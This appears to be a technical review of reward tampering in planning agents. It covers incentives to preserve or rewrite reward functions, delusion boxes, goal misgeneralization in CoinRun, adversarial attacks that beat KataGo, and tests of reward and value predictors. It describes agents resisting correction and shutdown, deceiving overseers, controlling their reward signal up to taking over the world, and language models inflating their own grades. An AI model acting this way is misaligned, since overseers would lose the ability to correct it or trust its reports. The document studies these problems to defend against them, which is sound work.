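| Private | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read the function, so the agent edits it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The function reveals nothing about how the world will develop | The agent edits the function because the user's reaction will tell it something useful |
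| State-based | The function scores states of the world and pays no attention to later versions of itself | The function pays a bonus for each update, so the agent updates it |

When all three assumptions hold, an anticipating agent can only have a motive to preserve its reward function, not to change it. For an ignoring agent, the first and third assumptions are enough to rule out any motive to influence the function. The second is unnecessary because the agent plans as if its later selves will not see the changed function, so it expects to learn nothing from the change.

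Everitt and colleagues derive these claims from causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each decision to whatever it can affect. If no path leads from an action, through a future reward function, to a reward that the agent counts, then changing that function cannot raise the agent's score. A diagram can rule out a motive in this way but cannot establish one, because the effect along an arrow may turn out to be zero. For this reason the paper claims only that a standard agent "may" have a motive to tamper. (It has none if its reward function already gives the maximum in every state.)

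Privacy is the easiest of the three to lose in practice. If a family reads a robot's reward function before deciding whether to let the robot into their kitchen, the function affects where the robot can go, so a plan to rewrite the function may score well even under the current one.

### Resistance to correction and shutdown

An anticipating agent protects a mistaken reward function just as it would a correct one, because it judges every proposed correction by the function the designers want to replace. The 2016 paper describes two other side effects. If the designers expect the utility function to change as the agent learns what they value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score.

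A standard agent can resist people for a different reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that tampering could bring the maximum reward at every step from then on, and that this prospect gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive its overseers beforehand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar argument in a formal model where an agent earns nothing after shutdown. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, successful tampering is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0. Both arguments concern optimal agents and do not give the probability that a real planner, with a short horizon and an imperfect world model, would find such a plan.

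Current-reward-function optimization does not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown either. If today's function rewards the robot for each drawer it opens, a plan in which somebody switches it off scores lower. The builder can have the robot plan as if nobody will press the switch, just as the ignoring agent plans as if it will never get a new reward function. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this approach in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

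Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to agents with a benevolent goal. An agent that is certain of its goal, and sees no corrective value in human oversight, scores higher if people are less likely to override it. A goal that protects human welfare rules out harming the overseers, but the agent could still persuade them or make them dependent on it. This single-author, theoretical paper establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength in real systems. Clark adds that the incentive can reverse in an agent that is unsure of its goal, which may prefer to leave people in control.

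### Learning the intended reward from the user

Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about the reward function and unable to influence what it should conclude about it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

The direct-learning agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose it initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Delivering either object then has an expected reward of 0. If the agent visits the user first, it will earn 2 per step if the answer is rocks and 1 if the answer is diamonds, an average of 1.5. So if it considers the user trustworthy, it goes straight to the user and then gathers the diamond.

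Daniel Dewey proposed a formula for this kind of agent in 2011. It has a pool of possible utility functions $u$ and a probability for each, given the history $h$ of its actions and observations:

$$u'(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that $u'$ is a single, fixed utility function. The rule for estimating what people want stays the same even when the agent's estimate changes a great deal.

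A direct learner has to work out, for each simulated future, what it would learn along the way. A programmer can easily build an ignoring agent instead, by computing the best current guess of the reward function and scoring all simulated futures with it. In the example, that guess gives every object a value of 0, so visiting the user gains nothing.

Direct learning requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relationship from data within the model. If the designer assumes that the user acts more or less rationally, the agent can't recognize tampered data. If the designer specifies the relationship badly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to obtain more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could include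 forcefully interrogating the user.

A counterfactual agent judges plans by the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the safe policy would have led to a function rewarding diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Flipping a parameter gains it nothing because that doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

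This design doesn't require specifying how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes, but the agent must be able to learn what causes the user's corrections. It may also ignore a real correction. For example, if the user only notices the mistake after watching the agent deliver a rock, the agent keeps using the old reward function, because under the safe policy there would have been no delivery and so no correction. Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can also require a lot of computation.

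Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns the reward function in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function. The agent then behaves like the ignoring agent and accepts further changes.

*MONA* (2025) shortens the agent's horizon rather than changing the reward function. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the current action, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by editing the file now to collect reward later. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that a bad action is good.

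### Tampering with what the reward function sees

The drawer robot can also leave its reward function intact and feed it false information. Once the robot has knocked the position sensor loose, its current reward function and its future one both reward the false reading, so current-reward-function optimization offers no protection against this. The 2016 paper notes the same problem with its chess program, which has no incentive to replace its utility function but may still tamper with the program that reports the result of the game.

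In a second gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. On one tile it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The room contains only one real diamond, so the plan with the highest reward is to cover the whole view with fake ones and then walk to the goal area.

The theoretical version of this problem is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced it in 2011 for agents patterned on AIXI. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarizes the argument, let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward it can earn without the box, on a scale where the box gives 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$,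 and doing without it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The box is therefore certain to be better once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is 67%, and for $r = 0.9$ it is 91%. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, so it will eventually use the box. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their observations. An agent that seeks knowledge does not consistently use the box, because it would learn little from observations it had chosen itself. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

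His remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Their state in his mental model satisfies him, and a film of happy dogs would not change that state.

In his first example, a hidden variable takes the value that a visible variable had one step earlier, and the agent earns 1 each time it matches the hidden variable. An agent that observes the visible variable can be right every time. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict the visible variable, which departs from a regular pattern on 1% of steps. The rules imply that its accuracy would fall to about 66% after 100 blind steps and eventually approach 50%. The agent therefore doesn't blind itself, because doing so would lower its expected utility.

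The protection comes from the agent's need for information, so, as Hibbard notes, it disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to watch. His two examples also don't prove the result for agents in general. In addition, the designer has to describe the goal in terms that will match something in a model the agent has not yet learned. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has more basic problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

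Everitt and colleagues call this approach belief-based reward, because the reward function takes the agent's belief about the world as input. It also raises the question of which version of the reward function judges future states. Suppose a world model represents 90% confidence that the drawer is open as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function, which rewarded an open drawer, would now reward a closed one. An anticipating agent may therefore have an incentive to prevent the retraining, or to ensure that the reward function changes to match, while an ignoring agent has no incentive to interfere. Someone who retrains a robot's world model should retrain or at least recheck the reward predictor that uses its states. This is harder when a person cannot interpret the states, as with MuZero.

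The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes show whether it has done the task. If a camera never shows the inside of the drawer, beliefs derived from that camera won't reliably include what is in there.

A reward function that evaluates the whole history of actions and observations can also work in principle. In the second gridworld, such a function could reward the agent only for the correct solution, which is to go up one tile, move right and stop. But a designer who knows the solution could program it directly.

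An easier precaution is to have the robot steer by the same camera that its reward function uses. If the robot then tapes a picture over the lens to inflate its reward, it gets worse at everything else it is trying to do. With separate cameras, it could cover the reward function's lens and still see where it is going.

### Agents with a tampering action

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let language models set their own reward. (Wireheading is an older word for reward tampering, and comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.) The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer,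 but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade for its own answer was the reward.

On summaries, the Llama model's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, but the gap was also about 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the selfgrade inflation was about 0.20. The Mistral model inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

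The low accuracy is weaker evidence of tampering than the high grades are. In the selfgrade condition, the reward did not depend on answer quality, so training did not push the model toward better answers. The models were also policies trained with REINFORCE and did not search over predicted rewards, so the experiment shows what training reinforces, not what a planner would choose.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained small reinforcement-learning agents on puzzles, with and without an action that let them tamper. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the tampering action and in 2 of 80 with it. On a harder puzzle, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it, where the researchers had expected 6 successes. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the action raised the success rate on the first puzzle only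 to 3 in 20. These rates may not carry over to other designs, because the agents had an unusual reward with an upper limit that an agent can reach and then stay at.

Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function would not have helped the self-grading models, because their reward function was "return the grade" throughout training. Giving a useless summary a perfect grade earns the highest possible reward under that function.

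### When today's function is wrong

In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the anticipating agent never tampers with anything, yet its true return of −36 is the worst in the table. The standard agent gets −15 because its tampering makes it deliver the diamond as well. Current-reward-function optimization preserves whatever reward function the designers wrote or trained, including their mistakes, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open the problem of specifying a good one.

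Suppose the reward model rates the far corner of the workspace 5 points too high. A planner that scores every future with this model will park the arm there. If the planner doesn't predict changes to its reward function, its designers can retrain the model and the arm will go back to the drawer. If it does predict them, it will predict that retraining keeps the arm out of the corner, score that as a loss of 5 points per step, and favour plans that prevent the retraining.

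## Testing what the reward and value predictors have learned

Designers can retrain a faulty reward model only if they notice the fault, and an ordinary accuracy test may miss it. Suppose a game gives a reward of 10 for touching a coin, and in every training level the coin lies beside the end wall. A network that predicts 10 at the coin and a network that predicts 10 at the wall make the same predictions on all of these levels, and on ten thousand new levels of the same kind. Both fit the data equally well, so the result depends on which is easier to learn, and that may be the wall because it is bigger.

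Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal or score that fits the training data but differs from the intended one in new situations. The rest of the planner can still work perfectly. If the coin moves, a planner that predicts 10 at the wall still uses its world model to jump over pits, avoid monsters and take the quickest route to the wall. The reward function was also correct, since the game gave reward for coins throughout and every training label was right.

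The reward predictor and the value predictor can go wrong separately. A reward predictor has to detect the event that produces reward, while a value predictor has to rely on signs of upcoming reward, such as a wall coming into view. These signs are good evidence in training but can mislead when the environment changes.

### A corridor with the coin on the other side

A robot stands in a corridor with a coin three steps to its left and a wall three steps to its right. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, nothing else gives any reward, and the discount is 0.9. In training the coin was always at the wall, so the value predictor predicts 2 everywhere to the robot's left, 7 one step to its right, and 9 at the wall. The world model is exact, and the reward predictor correctly predicts 10 for the coin.

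A planner that looks one step ahead reaches neither the coin nor the wall, so its scores come entirely from the value predictor. Going left scores $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and going right scores $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$, so the robot goes right. A three-step search reaches both ends of the corridor. Going left collects the coin on the third step and scores $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, while going right to the wall scores $0.9^3 \times 9 \approx 6.6$, so the robot goes left.

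Suppose the reward predictor also predicts the reward of 10 at the wall and nothing at the coin. The three-step search then scores the wall at 8.1, assuming the episode ends there as it always did in training, and the coin at about 1.5, so the robot goes right. Searching further ahead cannot help, because the predicted reward at the coin is zero in plans of any length.

| Reward predictor | Value predictor | Steps ahead | Straight left | Straight right | Robot goes |
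|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 1.8 | 6.3 | Right |
| Correct | Wrong | 3 | 8.1 | 6.6 | Left |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 1.5 | 8.1 | Right |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | 8.1 | 6.6 | Left |
| Wrong | Correct | 3 | 0 | 8.1 | Right |

In the last two rows, a deeper search makes the robot's choice worse. Searching deeper relies less on the value predictor and more on the reward predictor, which helps only if the reward predictor is more reliable. It also relies more on the world model, whose errors need separate tests.

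The search depth needed depends on where the robot is. With a correct reward predictor and a one-step search, the robot walks to the wall, which is six steps from the coin. A five-step search would keep it there indefinitely, because the coin is out of range and the wall still has a predicted value of 9. A six-step search would turn it round, since going to the coin scores about 5.9 and staying scores about 4.8. A builder who tested the three-step planner only from the middle of the corridor would not see that it gets stuck at the wall.

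A large enough error in the value predictor can outweigh even a reward that the search has found. With a three-step search, the robot would still choose the wall if the wall's predicted value were above $8.1/0.9^3$, or about 11.1. No state in this game can be worth more than 10, so capping predicted values at the highest possible return prevents that failure. The cap doesn't prevent the ordinary failure, in which the robot goes right because the predicted value is 7 there and only 2 on the left. The 7 is almost correct, because a robot one step to the right could still turn round and collect the coin for a return of 7.3. The harmful error is in the 2, because the true value one step to the left of the start is 9.

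### Actors and critics in CoinRun

The corridor is a simplified version of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to demonstrate the problem in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game where the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

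Each agent had an actor and a critic, as Dreamer does. Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by measuring its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the actor by letting it pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right instead of seeking the wall that the critic had learned to value. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

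These agents did not search. A planner that ranked its moves by the same critic would presumably stop at the wall instead of running through it, so tests of a trained policy don't reliably predict how a planner using that policy's critic will behave. A correct critic would not guarantee a correct policy either, which matters for designs like MuZero, whose search relies on a learned policy.

Keys were the misleading sign in another experiment, a maze game where agents earned reward for opening chests and needed keys to do so. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. A value function could have learned to rate keys highly because they were valuable in the training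 mazes, even if the reward predictor had correctly learned that only opening chests earned reward.

In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they picked the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training data, which never showed whether colour or shape mattered. The designer has to decide which one matters and then supply examples that show it.

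Langosco and colleagues also describe a formal test for telling a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how probable the behaviour is under a range of possible goals with how probable it is under a range of fixed policies. In a small gridworld, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that headed for the goal's old position, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The builder of a planner can more easily feed chosen situations to the reward and value predictors and read their outputs.

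Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. A predictor that relied on the wall would still have been right in about 98% of those levels, so average accuracy over the same mixture would barely have distinguished it from a correct one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins in any position. No single percentage works for every task, however. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

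*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested another remedy on CoinRun, letting agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The paper found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a warning system based on that state could not detect that the coin had moved. The same may be true of planners whose hidden states are trained only to predict reward, value and actions. Retraining the reward predictor alone would then not be enough, because the network that encodes the observations would already have discarded the information about the coin.

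The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports better results with an agent called ACE, which kept learning from images of the changed levels, without reward information from them, and generalized to pursuing the coin. The method requires access to the new situations, so a builder could use it only after finding out that the environment had changed.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go provides a much harder test of a value network inside a planner. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by playing itself and chooses moves with a tree search much like AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and their search used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

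The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this strategy by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go.

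In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move just before it. Its search used the exact rules and scored finished games correctly, so the error was in its value predictor, the second predictor in the corridor example. The results of the attacks against several versions of KataGo are below, with the amount of search given in positions per move.

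| Program under attack | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 / 1 million / 10 million | 97.3% / 82% / 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 / 100,000 | 47% / 17.5% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
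| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ in how long they trained and against whom, so only comparisons within a row show the effect of search. Giving the 2022 program about 2,400 times as much search reduced the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. The last two figures in that row come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Searching ten million positions took over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

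This is partly because search depth grows slowly with the number of positions searched. If KataGo seriously considered three moves in each position, searching 2,400 times as many positions would let it look only about seven moves further ahead. As long as the value network misjudges the ring in all of those positions, the larger search just averages more evaluations that contain the same mistake.

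The developer of KataGo responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring. The original attacker then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) broke all three defences they tested. One of these, the developer's continued training of KataGo on ring positions, failed against new versions of the ring and against a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position.

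The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. The program learned to beat every earlier attacker, but the last one still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions. That attacker had trained with about a quarter of the computation that the program had used. Another attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. The project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, concludes that the program is easy to attack until it searches a great deal. Given the 42% result, that conclusion holds only for the attacker whose win rate fell to 4%.

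For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer. The new program reached roughly top human strength when searching 32,768 positions, but lost 78% of games to a ring attack even when searching twice as many. The type of network is therefore probably not the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn which large rings are safe.

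KataGo's opponents steered it into these positions. A drawer robot has no such opponent, but its own search looks for states with high predicted values, whether or not the predictions are right. We can't tell from the Go results how likely the search is to find a state whose predicted value is wrongly high. Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the pattern from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

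### The outcome and the signal that reports it

A builder can test whether a predictor responds to a coin or to the wall next to it by moving the coin. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can never run a similar test to separate an intended outcome from the signal that reports it, because the agent learns about the outcome only through that signal.

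Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and software turns the image into the agent's reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number in front of the camera, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

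The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, which refutes the explanation based on the box. No experiment could refute the explanation based on the camera, since every reward passes through it. An agent that maximizes reward would therefore want to control what the camera sees, and to stop anyone from interfering. In the interview, Cohen rests this conclusion on five assumptions:

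1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the box as a vastly more plausible source than the camera.
4. It can find a cheap test.
5. It is able to secure lasting control of the signal, which Cohen thinks would require taking over the world.

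Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose the agent would earn a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and 1 per step from controlling the camera, and running the test reduces its total reward by 1. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$ and has $N$ steps left, the test is worthwhile when $0.4pN > 1$. That requires more than 250 steps if $p$ is 1%, and more than 2.5 billion if $p$ is one in a billion.

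Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that registers wins, and the agent could hardly test which is true by playing chess. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes him asking whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions.

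One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis could accommodate this with one exception, so that the reward is the number in front of the camera unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. Enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like somebody to study whether this works.

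Another objection is that the agent could rewrite the reward in its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would then shut the agent down, so it would still need to stop them to make the reward last.

Turner's argument that trained networks need not pursue reward could be a reply for policies, but not for a planner whose program maximizes predicted reward. The paper discusses several remedies, including shorter planning horizons, imitating people and risk aversion, along with concerns about each.

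No current planner described here comes close to meeting all five assumptions. A planner like TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead, does not design experiments to find out where its reward comes from. But the drawer robot's training data is already ambiguous. If the position sensor was right throughout training, the reward predictor may have learned to recognize either an open drawer or a sensor reading of "open". Current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues describe, does not help if the current predictor already rewards the reading.

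For some training examples, the builder can disconnect the sensor and have a person look in the drawer and supply the label. A similar problem remains, because the predictor might learn what the person will report instead of whether the drawer is open. This is still an improvement for a robot that can reach the sensor but cannot influence the person. As a planner becomes more capable, it gets harder to find a source of labels that its plans cannot affect.

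### A test procedure

The tests below need a simulator or a safe place to run the real system. They work best on a frozen copy of the predictors, since a system that keeps learning can change between tests.

1. List everything that always accompanied the reward in training, then build cases where each item appears without the others. For the drawer, there are four combinations of an open or closed drawer with a sensor that reads "open" or "closed". Suppose the reward predictor gives these results:

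| | Sensor reads "open" | Sensor reads "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Changing the sensor changes the prediction by 0.87, and changing the drawer changes it by 0.05, so this predictor has learned to predict reward from the sensor. On ordinary data, which contains only the top left and bottom right cells, the predictor would look excellent. The value predictor can be tested on the same kind of grid, as Langosco and colleagues did with and without the coin.

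2. Compare each predictor with real outcomes separately. For the reward predictor, compare single steps with the true reward. For the value predictor, start episodes from chosen states and measure the return. The planner's own behaviour exposes overrated states, such as the wall with its predicted 9 and actual 0, but it can hide underrated ones. If the robot starts one step to the left of the middle and turns back towards the wall, it earns nothing, and the prediction of 2 looks slightly too high. To discover that the state is worth 9, have a person or a script finish the task from there.

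3. Check the predictors on imagined states too, because those are what the planner scores. Carry out a plan, encode the real observation at the end, and compare the predicted value with the one for the imagined end state. If the prediction is right for the real state and wrong for the imagined one, the fault may lie in the world model.

4. Run the planner at several depths from the same starting states, including states it would reach only after a mistake. Record the true reward each time, then replace one component at a time to find the cause.

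| As depth increases, the true reward | Likely fault | What to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Value predictor | End values, with measured returns |
| Stays low | Reward predictor, or a reward still beyond the horizon | Predicted rewards, with true ones |
| Falls | Reward predictor, world model, or states that only a deeper search finds and overrates | Each in turn, starting with the world model |

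5. Inspect the plans with the highest scores, and split each score into predicted rewards and end value. In the corridor, the one-step plan that goes right gets all of its 6.3 from the end value, so a reviewer should ask what the robot is supposed to earn at the wall. Run some of these plans to the end and have somebody look at the result, not only at the sensor that produced the training labels.

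6. After a repair, look for new failures instead of only repeating the old tests. Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against a fixed attack was cheap, but every repaired program lost to a newly trained attacker. Retest both predictors even if only one was at fault. A value predictor that learned from the old reward predictor's output keeps its old estimates until somebody retrains it as well.

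## Measuring exploitation where the planner searches, and limiting the search

A reward model can pass every test its designers think of and still incorrectly score the plans that a search generates. The planner scores hundreds of new plans at every step, and few of them may resemble the test cases or the training data. To measure the resulting loss, Bakshi and Bose ran one robot planner with a perfect reward model and then with learned ones, and recorded the true return as they increased the strength of the search.

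### The same planner with perfect and learned reward models

The main experiments used five simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, a two-legged and a one-legged figure run forward. In the other three, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For each task, a network first learned to imitate recorded behaviour. This network, the cloned policy, was already good at the arm tasks in the table below, and opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

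At each step, the planner took the cloned policy's next 20 movements and added random noise to make 256 proposals. It then used MPPI to choose its movement, with a temperature of 3 for a gentle search and 0.01 for a hard one. For a baseline without search, Bakshi and Bose averaged all 256 proposals equally. The planner predicted the results of its movements with the exact simulator, so the world model could not cause any of the failures.

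The learned reward models were small networks trained on comparisons of two clips. For the running tasks, crowd workers made the comparisons and agreed with the true ranking 73% of the time on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper. For the arm, a program that made deliberate mistakes supplied labels that were right 86–88% of the time. The two researchers also labelled several hundred pairs themselves without seeing the true returns. When they picked a winner on the drawer task, they were right about 98% of the time.

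The table gives the true return, with successful runs in brackets.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal average, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Perfect reward model, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
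| Learned reward model, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned reward model, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

With a perfect reward model, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the figure usually fell over before the episode ended. A 20-step plan often ends before the fall it leads to. With a learned reward model, hard search did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The human labels gave the worst result on the drawer, which stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below. Combining both researchers' labels, 500 in all, did not help.

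More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 program labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319. Human labels were not always worse than the program's, since hard search on the plate task scored 1,066 with one researcher's labels and 499 with the program's labels for the same pairs.

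On the window task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. The noise used to create the proposals made them only slightly worse there, and selecting among them more than made up for it. On the other tasks, the noise made the average proposal considerably worse than the original plan, and selecting with the learned reward models recovered only part of that loss.

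The failures also occurred when the planner used a learned world model instead of the exact simulator. Hard search still improved results with the perfect reward model on HalfCheetah and the drawer task, but with the learned reward model, the drawer result fell from 842 to 650 as the search got harder. With a reward model that used camera images, the planner opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs under hard search.

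Best-of-n selection failed in a similar way. The robot drew n noisy copies of the cloned policy's next movement and executed the one that a learned verifier scored highest. Executing a single noisy copy at each step earned returns of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 copies lowered these returns to 530 and 375. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy copy at every n. However, even with a perfect verifier, best-of-n in this setup only matched the cloned policy without noise.

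### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Builders usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data. On this test, the drawer model trained on 500 program labels was right 88% of the time. Bakshi and Bose also compared its scores with the true returns across the planner's 256 proposals and found a correlation of only 0.07. If both follow bell curves, that means ordering about 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The Hopper model's predicted rewards had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true ones on its labelled data, but 0.66 across the planner's proposals, equivalent to ordering about 73% of pairs correctly.

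The comparisons in the two tests differ in difficulty. A held-out pair might show one arm opening the drawer and another waving in the air, which is easy to judge. The planner's proposals are all small variations on one plan, so they are harder to compare.

This also explains why the most accurate labels produced the worst planner. The reward model trained on 300 human labels had a held-out accuracy of 97%, the highest in the study. But the person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs "can't tell", and the model's accuracy was measured only on decided pairs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the human labels with the true ranking of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result, but when they left out the 55 undecided pairs instead, the drawer never opened. In a recorded run with the human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the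 handle, an error that is easy to miss in a clip.

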